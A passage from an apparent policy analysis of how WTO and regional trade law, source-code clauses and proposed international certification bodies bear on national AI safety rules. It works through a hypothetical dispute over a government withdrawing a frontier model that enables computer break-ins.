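WTO law comes fairly close to this. In *EC–Hormones*, the panel read the requirement that measures be "based on" Codex standards as a requirement to conform to them, which would have made the 1995 vote nearly binding. The Appellate Body rejected that reading because it would not lightly assume that governments had accepted such a strict obligation. A government can still choose stricter protection if a risk assessment supports it. The TBT Agreement is less strict still. Under *EC–Sardines*, the complaining country has to show that the international standard would have been effective and appropriate for the other government's aims.

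The EU and China kept their bans on ractopamine after losing the Codex vote. But while a government that follows the Codex standard doesn't need its own assessment, one that wants more protection must produce or borrow the science to support its rule. The EU has the resources to do this for a frontier AI model, but a small country may well give up its stricter rule instead.

Requiring a two-thirds majority would prevent such narrow results. The ractopamine limits would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast, so 46 governments could have blocked them. When a standard is blocked, each government can set its own rule. That suits cautious governments, but developers would then face many conflicting tests.

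### AI forums outside trade

None of the general forums on AI can bind a government the way a WTO ruling is meant to. The question is whether any of them could earn enough legitimacy to write a standard or settle facts for a dispute. The table shows how five of them work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, existed long before modern AI.

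| Forum | Members | How it decides | Technical staff | Recent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Sets its own procedures and looks for broad scientific agreement | The experts themselves, who review existing research | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members; companies and civil society attend | Discussion, summarised by two co-chairs | None of its own; it receives the panel's reports | Co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 meeting |
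| OECD | About 40 countries, by invitation | Consensus, mostly on non-binding recommendations | Policy analysts and economists | Updated framework for developers' safety reports |
| ITU | Nearly all governments; companies and universities can join | Normally consensus, on voluntary technical standards | Engineers sent by governments and companies | A commission on access to AI, July 2026 |
| Network of government AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, UK, EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China | Agreement, with no power to bind anyone | Staff of national institutes, some of whom test frontier models | Joint tests, including tests of AI agents in 2025 |

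The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. In February 2026, however, it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Euronews (2026) quotes the American representative, Lauren Lovelace: "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate."

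The refusal of one democracy, the US, doesn't destroy the panel's legitimacy on Buchanan and Keohane's standard. They observe that if a body exists to restrain unjust wars, opposition from a democracy fighting one would hardly count against it. The US has a similar motive to resist outside scrutiny of AI because most frontier developers are based there, though its objection may also be sincere. The refusal still limits what the panel can achieve. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the US has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and the panel can't demand access to any of it.

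Governments disagreed about how closely they should control the scientists on the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more influence over nominations. Rich countries strongly opposed this and largely prevailed. On the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, and a cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel published its preliminary report less than five months after it was appointed, without needing any government's approval.

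The panel's claim to be heard therefore depends heavily on its independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report leaves unresolved how it understands, secures and demonstrates that independence. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Governments didn't want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone, but the United Nations' *FAQ* names that office and its head as the coordinators, with ITU and UNESCO staff taking part. Members must disclose their interests, and the UN doesn't review the panel's findings. Buchanan and Keohane would also want the panel to publish its procedures and its reasons for including or leaving out evidence, particularly since the founding resolution let the panel write its own rules.

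The Dialogue has the strongest claim to legitimacy based on participation. In July 2026, 163 countries sent delegations to its first meeting in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN presented the Dialogue as a correction to a system in which countries with advanced AI industries write most of the rules, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

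The Dialogue has produced little that could help A and B. The co-chairs' summary records areas of "emerging convergence", such as the need to build capacity as well as access. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reviewed the governments' statements and found very little in them about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace or security. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York.

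Giving every government an equal seat also doesn't give everyone affected an equal voice. In the consultations before Geneva, governments made building countries' AI capacity their top priority, while most other groups put safety first. A vote among governments could therefore give safety less weight than their citizens would. International organisations differ in whom they listen to. Gagliani (2021), in *Techno-Economic Governance in the 21st Century*, contrasts the WTO, where governments have traditionally done nearly everything, with the World Intellectual Property Organization, where companies and civil society have long had a role. On AI, the two have begun to converge.

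The OECD is in nearly the opposite position to the Dialogue. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding credit its AI principles with influencing policy in more than 70 countries, many more than belong to it. The OECD's members must agree unanimously to invite a new one, and a similar rule disqualified the dolphin agreement in *US–Tuna II*. Non-members can sign up to the AI principles, but only after others have drafted them. If A copied an OECD threshold, a panel would probably deny A the benefit of Article 2.5.

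The ITU would have a much better chance of qualifying, since nearly every government belongs to it and it has set technical standards for generations. Its recent work on AI is mostly about other things. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the roughly 44-member commission that the ITU helped to launch in July. Heads of state sit on it beside executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That aim is worthwhile, but a commission that includes frontier developers would be a poor choice to judge them, for the same reasons that industry seats on standards committees are a worry.

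The network of AI institutes has the people who could run break-in tests, but it also has the narrowest membership. None of its members can speak for China, which is promoting its own organisation for AI cooperation. A standard from the network would probably fail the openness principle unless every WTO member could join. Opening the network would not give new members much influence at first. According to the UN panel's findings, as reported in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The sixth WTO principle, help for developing countries, therefore matters more here than it does for simpler products.

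### Whether science is enough

A more radical view is that a scientific body needs no votes or seats, because a model breaks into computers at the same rate whoever measures it. Supporters of the hormone and ractopamine standards similarly argued that governments voting no were rejecting a fact, since the joint United Nations expert committee had found the residues safe.

They were partly right, since governments cannot establish by vote how a substance affects the heart. But the expert committee's limit on ractopamine also involved a value judgement. The committee relied on a study of six healthy volunteers, in which a daily dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect. It divided this by 50 to allow for differences between people and for the small size of the study, and rounded the result, 1.34, down to 1 microgram. In 2009 the EU's food safety authority objected that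 six people were too few, and that one of them had dropped out with a pounding heart. Dividing by 500 would have given about 0.13 micrograms. Scientists can advise on how large the margin should be, but the choice also depends on how much risk of error people will accept.

The same choice arises in the withdrawal case. A accepts 10 break-ins a year, and supervised access would leave an estimated 6. If an international body of scientists doubled every estimate, because customers use models in ways that testers don't foresee, the estimate would become 12 and the withdrawal would look necessary. If the body had the same test results but left the estimate at 6, A's order would look excessive.

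Even the decision about what to report involves a view of risk. Maria Ressa, who chairs the UN panel with Yoshua Bengio, told The National that it took a cautious approach and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. This guards against false claims, but a strict consensus rule could also leave out a danger, such as a new kind of attack that 25 of the 40 experts thought likely and 15 doubted. Under *EC–Asbestos*, a government may rely on a respected minority scientific opinion, so a WTO panel that treated the UN report as the limit of what science supports would take away a freedom that trade law allows.

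The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. How long to wait is therefore a policy decision that scientists have no special right to make for everyone. United Nations University (2025) accordingly recommends that scientific consensus bodies stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, and the UN panel's mandate follows that approach.

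Any government can also abuse the reply that acceptable risk is a political choice by describing a favour to its own industry as a difference in values. A's untested 95-unit model would therefore count against A even if every voter there supported the limit of 10.

Some proposals try to combine scientific and political authority in one report. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council approve the panel's annual report, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The council could add dissenting footnotes and, by the same majority, change the wording. Governments might take such a report more seriously because their own representatives would have approved it. But two-thirds of the council could also soften a true finding that embarrassed them. Footnotes are a safer way to record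 political disagreement, because readers can still see what the scientists wrote.

It would be better for governments to vote on how many break-ins to accept and for scientists to keep control of the estimates. That leaves open which governments should vote. A's parliament can speak for people in A, but the model also breaks into computers in other countries, whose people have at least as good a claim to a say in the limit as B's developer does. Their governments can join a WTO case as third parties and give the panel their views, but the panel would decide only whether A had broken its promises to B.

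## Treaty clauses that decide a conflict in advance

Countries that sign both a trade agreement and a safety treaty could avoid much of the argument over a conflict between them by writing down in advance which one prevails. A tribunal would then only have to check whether the clause fits the facts. Countries can also agree on a fair rule more easily while nobody knows whose model will fail a test.

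If the drafters don't include such a clause, the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply. The later of two treaties on the same subject prevails between countries that joined both. If one country joined only the earlier treaty, that treaty governs its relations with the others. A safety treaty signed in 2028 could therefore, in principle, override country A's trade promises to the treaty's other members, but country B would keep its rights under the trade treaty if it stayed out.

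### Naming the treaty that prevails

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Canada, Mexico and the United States brought into force in 1994, included rules for conflicts with other treaties. In the text that the International Trade Administration publishes, Article 103 gave NAFTA priority over the three countries' other agreements. Article 104 made an exception for "specific trade obligations" in a short list of environmental treaties on endangered species, the ozone layer and hazardous waste. These obligations prevailed over NAFTA, provided that a country with several "equally effective and reasonably available" ways to meet one chose the way least inconsistent with NAFTA.

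The clause did not protect Canada in *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000). An American waste company sued after Canada stopped exports of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, to the United States. Canada pointed to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, but the clause would give that treaty priority only once it was in force for all three countries, and the United States never ratified it. The tribunal ruled for the company and added that even if the convention had applied, Canada would have had to comply with it in the way least inconsistent with the trade agreement.

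The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA in 2020. The three governments signed it in 2018 without a clause like NAFTA's, then added one through the *Protocol of Amendment* (Government of Canada, 2020). The new Article 1.3, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, lists seven treaties. It drops the Basel Convention from NAFTA's list and adds others, such as those on whaling and wetlands. The trade agreement "shall not preclude" a country from taking a measure to comply with one of these treaties, provided that the measure's primary purpose is not to impose a disguised restriction on trade.

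Suppose a safety treaty on the list requires A to inspect the code of every frontier model before sale, and the trade agreement forbids this. Under NAFTA's wording, A would have to read the code at the developer's office if that worked as well as taking a copy, so a tribunal would have to compare methods of inspection, which is technical work. Under the USMCA's wording, A could take a copy unless A's main purpose was protectionist, so the tribunal would have to judge A's motives. A's refusal to test its own 95-unit model would then be useful evidence.

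Neither clause would protect A's 100-unit threshold if the number came only from A's own law, because both cover only what the listed treaty obliges a country to do. Drafters who want to protect withdrawals would therefore need to make withdrawal a duty in the safety treaty, define when it applies, and include a way to update the definition. NAFTA named the ozone treaty as amended in June 1990, and the three governments had to agree in writing to cover later amendments. That process is slow for a limit on training computation. Kushe and Mugdha suggest that trade agreements set up a standing committee on AI with the power to update technical annexes.

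A conflict clause also applies only within the agreement that contains it. The USMCA reaffirms its members' rights at the WTO, so a government that lost a dispute under Article 1.3 could still bring it to a WTO panel.

### Banning trade with countries that stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under Article 4, members must ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and exports to them. The ban also covers some products that contain the chemicals. A country outside the protocol can be exempted if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the protocol's limits.

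The ban kept production from moving to countries without limits, and it gave outsiders a reason to join. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The ban wasn't the only reason, since the protocol also gave developing countries extra time and a fund to pay for the change. Refusing goods because of where they come from goes against one of the WTO's most basic rules, but no government challenged the ban there, and once every country had joined, none was left outside to complain.

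An AI treaty could copy this design by forbidding its members to buy frontier models from countries outside it. Suppose joining would cost B's developer €1 billion a year in testing and delays. If the treaty's members buy €500 million a year of its models, B has little reason to join. If they buy €6 billion, staying out would cost the developer six times as much as joining.

The comparison with CFCs has a serious weakness, though, because the United States was a leading producer of CFCs and supported the protocol. Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, and if neither government joined an AI treaty, the treaty's trade ban would cut members off from the best models and probably provoke retaliatory tariffs. The exemption for non-members that comply would still be worth copying, because it ties the ban to conduct and makes it look much less like discrimination.

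### Asking the WTO for a waiver

Governments that doubt whether trade rules allow a measure can ask other WTO members to waive the rules. They did this for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep rebel groups from financing wars with rough diamonds. Countries in the scheme accept rough diamonds only from each other and only with a certificate. This was a legal problem because a WTO member can't refuse goods from one country that it accepts from another, as the jewellery trade magazine JCK explained at the time.

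WTO members approved the waiver on 15 May 2003 and backdated it to 1 January, when the scheme began. They presented it as a matter of legal certainty, which avoided any admission that the scheme broke the rules. It covered countries in the scheme and any other member that gave notice of wanting to join. The first waiver ran until the end of 2006, according to the diamond news service IDEX Online, and members have renewed it since. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) shows that another request for an extension was on the agenda in December 2024.

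A WTO waiver firmly protects a safety scheme while it lasts and leaves a panel almost nothing to decide, but governments have to keep renewing it. The American law that implements the Kimberley scheme applies only while a waiver or a UN Security Council decision is in force, so if the waiver lapsed, controls at the American border could end too.

A WTO waiver for AI would meet resistance from the countries with the most to lose from it. The rules let three-quarters of the members (125 of 166) grant a waiver, but in practice members seek consensus. Holding a vote would therefore be a big step, but it would let members grant a waiver over American objections, which they cannot do with an appointment to the Appellate Body.

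A waiver also cannot improve a weak scheme. In November 2025, a small number of Kimberley Process participants blocked a new definition of conflict diamonds after three years of work (Parker, 2025, *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*).

### Leaving the question open

Governments sometimes choose to leave open which treaty prevails in a conflict. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which more than 130 countries adopted in January 2000, lets importing countries assess genetically modified organisms before admitting them. Exporters such as the United States and Canada wanted it to leave WTO rights untouched, and the EU refused to make it the weaker treaty. To satisfy both sides, the preamble states that the protocol doesn't change rights and obligations under existing agreements, but adds that this statement is "not intended to subordinate" the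 protocol to other agreements.

Rivera-Torres (2003), in *The Biosafety Protocol and the WTO*, thought that fears of a clash between the two might be misplaced. That same year the United States, Canada and Argentina brought *EC–Biotech*, their case against European restrictions on genetically modified crops. The EU asked the panel to interpret WTO rules in the light of the protocol, which supports precaution where the science is uncertain. The EU relied on the Vienna Convention, which requires interpreters to take account of relevant international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties".

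According to the American Society of International Law's summary, *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the panel held that the protocol did not apply because none of the three complainants had joined it. The panel also avoided deciding whether precaution is a general principle of law, calling the question complex and unsettled. The preamble's careful balance therefore had no effect on the ruling.

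The panel may have set an even higher bar. A trade-law blog post, *WTO and MEAs* (2007), describes the panel's "heavy hint" that "parties" could mean all WTO members, not only the governments in the dispute.

If a treaty can affect how WTO rules are read only when every WTO member has joined it, almost no AI treaty could ever count. Taiwan belongs to the WTO but can't join most UN treaties, so even the Montreal Protocol would probably fail the test. This seems a good reason to reject such a strict test. But without some limit, two governments could sign a treaty and change what WTO rules mean for everyone. In 2011, in a dispute over aircraft subsidies, the Appellate Body called for a "delicate balance" between a member's other obligations and a consistent reading of WTO law. It didn't settle whether "the parties" means all WTO members.

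In the withdrawal case, suppose A has joined a treaty requiring it to withdraw any model that breaks out, and B hasn't. A panel that followed *EC–Biotech* would not have to take the treaty into account when interpreting A's trade promises. If both had joined, the panel could use the treaty under the narrower reading of "parties" but could ignore it under the strict one.

The treaty would still give A some help. The *EC–Biotech* panel accepted that other treaties can help show what words mean, much as a dictionary does. If 80 countries had agreed on the 100-unit threshold, B would also find it harder to show that A had chosen the number to suit its own companies. And a voluntary testing standard drawn up under the treaty might qualify as an international standard under the TBT Agreement if every WTO member could take part in writing it. If major governments are likely to reject an AI treaty,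 its technical work should therefore stay open to them.

Developing countries had a particular interest in the ruling. *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, an analysis by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes that many of them were then struggling to reconcile their trade rules with their food safety and environmental policies. A small country that relies on a safety treaty instead of doing its own research could find that the treaty doesn't count at the WTO.

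### Promises not to ask for source code

Trade agreements can also decide the conflict in favor of commercial interests, by limiting in advance what a safety inspector may demand. Many now forbid governments to require access to a foreign company's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of selling software. One good reason for this is that a government could pass the code to the company's local rivals. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, describes the clauses as protection against that.

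The clauses differ mainly in their exceptions. Article 14.17 in the *Electronic Commerce* chapter of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure, and has no exception for investigations. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), covers all software and the algorithms in its code but has an exception for investigations.

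Newer agreements follow variations of the same pattern. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, compares the EU–India agreement, whose text came out in February 2026, with India's agreement with the United Kingdom. The United States has also concluded ten "agreements on reciprocal trade" since 2025, with partners including Malaysia, Argentina and Taiwan.

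| Agreement | What a government may not demand as a condition of sale or business | What an inspector may still see |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software | Code of software for critical infrastructure |
| USMCA | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | Both, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
| UK–India | Source code and the algorithms in it, but not descriptions of them in documents | Code, for investigations and similar proceedings, including for "algorithmic accountability" |
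| EU–India | Source code, including code inside products | Code, for investigations and similar proceedings, or as a competition remedy |
| US reciprocal agreements | Source code, "a particular technology" and "other proprietary knowledge" of US companies | Source code and algorithms, for a specific investigation or similar proceeding |

None of these clauses stops A from running its break-in tests, because a tester can use a model without reading its code. They matter when an inspector wants to know why a model behaves as it does, or whether a safeguard works as the developer describes. A developer might also try to extend them to safety documents. The UK–India agreement rules out that reading, while Kushe thinks the EU–India text encourages it by not addressing the question.

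Kushe's main objection is that the exceptions let officials see the code only once a case is under way, while faults in a medical or lending system are best found before anyone uses it. This is a fair worry, but the exceptions may be wider than Kushe allows. If a regulator had to suspect something first, the words "inspection" and "examination" would add very little to "investigation". The text could therefore cover a check on one named product before its release.

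The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) raises a different objection, that nobody yet knows what an effective audit of a complex AI system looks like or how much developers will have to disclose. A clause that fixes the limits now may forbid a test that hasn't been invented yet. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, lists the bans among the barriers to software oversight, even with their exceptions.

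Some evidence suggests that these clauses already shape safety law. Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, obtained internal European Commission documents on the draft AI Act. According to the press report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the documents show that a digital trade agreement led the EU to restrict authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code. The final Act lets national authorities see a high-risk system's source code only when other checks have proved insufficient. The restriction might be sensible anyway, but if the report is right, it is a rare documented case of a trade agreement narrowing a safety rule before anyone had sued.

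### May A keep a copy of the weights?

Suppose A's law requires every developer of a model above the threshold to keep a current copy of the model's weights on a server that A's regulator can use at any time. B objects that A may see the weights only while investigating a particular model. Which of them is right depends on which agreement they have signed.

Neither the CPTPP's article nor the USMCA's mentions weights, which developers usually store in separate files from the code. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps", as does *Digital Trade*, the UK Government's official text of the UK–India chapter. B could argue that the weights determine every step the model takes. A would answer that the USMCA protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and that a file of numbers isn't source code. A has the better argument, so its standing access probably breaches neither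 article. This is odd, because a thief could run the model with the weights but not with the code alone.

The American reciprocal agreements reverse the result. Their ban on demanding "other proprietary knowledge" almost certainly covers weights, but their exception mentions only source code and algorithms. Under a literal reading, Malaysia could examine an American developer's code during an investigation but not its weights. Malaysia could answer that an order to one company in an investigation isn't a condition for doing business. That argument would fail if the company refused and Malaysia took its model off the market, because handing over the weights would then be a condition for doing business.

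Suppose a tribunal decides that weights do count as source code. A could not keep a permanent copy under the USMCA, because access has to be for a "specific" purpose. A could instead open a separate examination of each new model, hold the weights for 30 days and then delete them. With a new model every four months, the regulator would have the weights for 90 days a year. B would object that requiring this for every model makes access a condition of sale. But the USMCA's exception applies to the whole article, so A would probably win.

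A would have a weaker case under the CPTPP, since the article has no such exception. A could argue that a frontier model isn't mass-market software, which is plausible for a version built for one bank but not for a chatbot with millions of subscribers. Otherwise it would have to rely on the general exceptions and meet their necessity test.

Access for specific examinations would be enough in the withdrawal case, because the break-ins gave A ample reason to open one. A would mainly lose the chance to check a model that the developer had changed between examinations. The USMCA partly remedies this by letting regulators require a developer to "preserve" code as well as hand it over. If the same applied to weights, A could make the developer keep every released version and then test the exact one that broke out. Kushe likewise wants rules that specify which version of a constantly retrained system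 an auditor examines and that require developers to keep their logs.

B also has a safety argument against permanent copies. If 20 governments each kept one, thieves would have 20 more places to steal the model from. The European Commission can already demand a model's weights when it evaluates that model, without keeping permanent copies of every model. A would be wise to accept the same limit even where its trade agreements don't impose it.

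### Where governments now stand

The United States has changed its position on these clauses twice. It promoted them for years, in regional agreements and in talks on electronic commerce among some WTO members, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support in those talks for rules on source code and data flows. Its stated reason, quoted in the Canadian magazine The Monitor, was "to preserve the ability of the government to regulate the technology sector", particularly AI. Public Citizen, which welcomed the withdrawal, regards the second Trump administration's digital trade policy as a gift to large technology companies.

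The ten reciprocal agreements are the clearest sign of the return to the old position. Their source code rules bind only the partner countries, and they set up no tribunal to interpret the words "specific investigation". A government that thinks the other side has broken the agreement can act under its own law, after consulting "when practicable". The agreement with Bangladesh lets the United States bring back tariffs if consultations fail. So although the clause settles priority in advance, one of the parties still has to apply it. If Bangladesh asked for a model's code and the developer objected, the US government would decide whether the request fell within the exception.

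In its resolution of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, the European Parliament called for future digital trade agreements to preserve "the technical access needed by regulators" to enforce the AI Act, a phrase broad enough to include access to model weights. The Parliament also wanted civil society and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms, which goes far beyond any of the exceptions above and would alarm developers. It also proposed a WTO working group on AI. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which negotiates the EU's trade agreements, but most of those agreements need the Parliament's consent.

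The United States, Mexico and Canada are reviewing the USMCA. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, from an association of trade compliance professionals, found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government texts by July 2026. It lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change. A short letter could protect weights as strictly as code, let regulators examine a named model's weights before or after its release, and require the developer to preserve each version it sells. Developers would know that no government could demand a permanent copy, and a regulator could still get the weights the day after a break-in.

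## A safety body that sets standards and certifies

Even when a treaty specifies what inspectors may look at, each government still has to do its own inspecting. Some researchers propose a new international body to take over part of that work, which would set safety standards and check whether countries meet them. The body would judge only safety. Each government would decide under its own laws whether to restrict trade with countries that fail to meet the standards, within the limits of trade law.

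### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan of this kind is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would practise jurisdictional certification, which means judging how well a country regulates AI instead of judging each company or model. The plan leaves out systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

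The IAIO's auditors would check whether a country had written the international standards into its law and whether its regulator could enforce them. The regulator would still deal with the developers, so international officials would rarely need to see how a developer trains its models. This would help keep trade secrets within the country.

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, based on licences. A developer would need a licence for each model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Before training began, the developer would have to tell its regulator about the data, hardware and training procedure, and the developer or outside testers would then assess the model's risks. The developer itself would also need a licence, based on its security and its record of following the rules. Data centres with more than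 about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too, and they could not supply computing power to unlicensed developers.

A small country might not have the staff to monitor its AI companies, so it could ask the International AI Organization (IAIO) to do it, though the country would have to impose any penalties itself. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared international inspection to the regular inspection of a lift. People would trust a lift less if the building's owner had checked it than if an outside inspector had.

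The plan relies on trade restrictions for enforcement. Members would ban imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. In the strongest version, a country must adopt these bans to be certified.

Suppose country A wants to lift its ban on models from an uncertified country because its customers would gain €300 million a year. If the ban is voluntary, A can lift it. If the ban is a condition of certification, lifting it would cost A its certificate and the €2 billion a year that its AI companies earn in other member countries, so A would do better to keep the ban. But if a few large markets left the scheme and those earnings fell to €200 million a year, A would do better to leave as well. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key country could lead others to leave in this way.

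### What the plan borrows from aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related rules.

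This arrangement is useful because governments share a standard but can act without waiting for each other. In 2015 a Russian airliner crashed soon after leaving Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt, and Britain stopped its flights to and from the airport on its own authority. ICAO also organises help for countries that don't meet the standard. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

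The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits countries in a similar way, but ports enforce its standards. They can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short. Ships from other countries can also face inspections and delays if they have used that country's ports, so shipowners elsewhere have a reason to avoid those ports. The IAIO's ban on goods made with uncertified AI would similarly affect companies in countries that had passed.

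The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to fight money laundering, examines whether a country has adopted its 40 recommendations. It also assesses 11 outcomes to see whether the authorities carry out their laws in practice. It then puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list.

Trager and colleagues offer two figures to show that these systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO began, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But aircraft also improved enormously between 1944 and 2019, which may explain part of the fall in accidents. The FATF figure measures the adoption of rules rather than their effect on money laundering, which is very hard to measure. The plan has better support from a study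 Trager and colleagues cite, which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

Unlike ships and aircraft, an AI model can be used in a country without physically entering it. A government can order companies in its territory not to buy or host an uncertified model, but people there may still reach it on a server abroad. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and think export controls will have to change to account for this.

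### *US–Shrimp*: certifying countries under trade law

The United States has already defended a scheme of this kind at the WTO, against a complaint by India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand. Sea turtles drown in shrimp trawlers' nets, so American trawlers had to fit turtle excluder devices, which let the turtles escape. In 1989 Congress banned shrimp imports from countries whose fleets endangered turtles. A country could avoid the ban if American officials certified that its fishing posed no threat to turtles or that it protected them about as well as the United States did.

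In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban. The GATT has an exception for measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, and the turtles counted as such a resource. The United States had also imposed similar duties on its own fleet. But the United States lost under the opening paragraph of the exceptions, because its officials ran the certification in a rigid and discriminatory way.

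For example, fourteen countries around the Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to introduce the devices and received much more help with the technology than other countries, which had four months. The short deadline resulted from an American court ruling, but the Appellate Body held that a government is responsible for the acts of its courts.

The United States kept the law and rewrote the guidelines in 1999. Malaysia sued again and lost in the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (2001). The table compares the two versions and adds the rule each change suggests for AI.

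| American practice before the 1998 ruling | Practice under the 1999 guidelines | Rule for an AI certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Officials certified a country with a turtle problem only if it required essentially the American device | A country could qualify with another programme that was "comparable in effectiveness" | Accept any system of oversight that works as well |
| Officials refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if trawlers had used the device | The guidelines let such shrimp in | Admit a model that passes the tests, wherever it was made |
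| The US negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants | It joined talks in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia | Offer serious talks to every country that the ban would affect |
| A rejected country got no hearing, no reasons and no appeal | Officials had to explain a preliminary refusal, suggest remedies and invite more information | Explain each refusal and let the country answer it |

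Malaysia argued in the second case that the United States had to conclude a treaty before it could impose a ban. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, because this would have given every country in the talks "in effect, a veto". It held that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate a treaty were enough, as long as they continued. It also confirmed that a government may make access to its market depend on policies it chose on its own.

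The ruling is encouraging for the IAIO, but it doesn't settle whether a ban on uncertified AI would be lawful. The turtle ban only had to relate to conservation, whereas an AI ban would normally have to be "necessary" to protect health or public order, which is harder to show. Trager and colleagues think their proposed bans would probably pass this test because the bans would follow internationally agreed standards. The IAIO's standards might also qualify for the TBT Agreement's presumption in favour of international standards if every WTO member could help write them.

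The plan is weakest under *US–Shrimp* because it bans so much. Members would refuse a washing machine if its designers had used a model from an uncertified country, even though the machine can't break into anyone's computer. This is very similar to refusing shrimp that trawlers had caught safely. Members could exempt products that pass the members' own safety tests, but this would weaken the incentive to seek a certificate, since a developer could get into the market one model at a time. Accepting that weaker incentive would be sensible, for the same reason that the Montreal Protocol's exemption is worth copying.

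Certifiers should also expect to help countries that struggle to meet the standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that this help would give those countries greater access to advanced AI, since future rules may cut off countries with poor oversight. *US–Shrimp* gives a legal reason to offer the help evenly.

### The withdrawal case with a certifier

If A and B both belonged to the IAIO, its auditors would certify each country by examining its law and its regulator. They would not test the model that A withdrew, and neither government could certify itself. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some seats on the IAIO's board for countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. B would probably have one of those seats, so it would need to abstain from any vote on its own certificate.

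A certificate might have prevented the dispute by exposing the problem earlier. If the international standard had required every country to test its models above 80 units of training computation before release, B's regulator would have tested the 120-unit model before anyone in A could buy it. A short test might still have missed the problem, since 50 sessions have only about a 45% chance of producing a break-in. An auditor who checked only that B's law required a test would not have noticed how short it was.

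The same standard would require A to test its 95-unit model or lose its certificate. That would resolve B's complaint about A's 100-unit threshold, at least in this case. But while the IAIO was negotiating the threshold, A's developers would lobby for 100 units. Two of the twelve people who wrote the IAIO plan worked at Microsoft, and the plan warns that industry may capture standards bodies. It points to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives economic, social and environmental members equal voting power.

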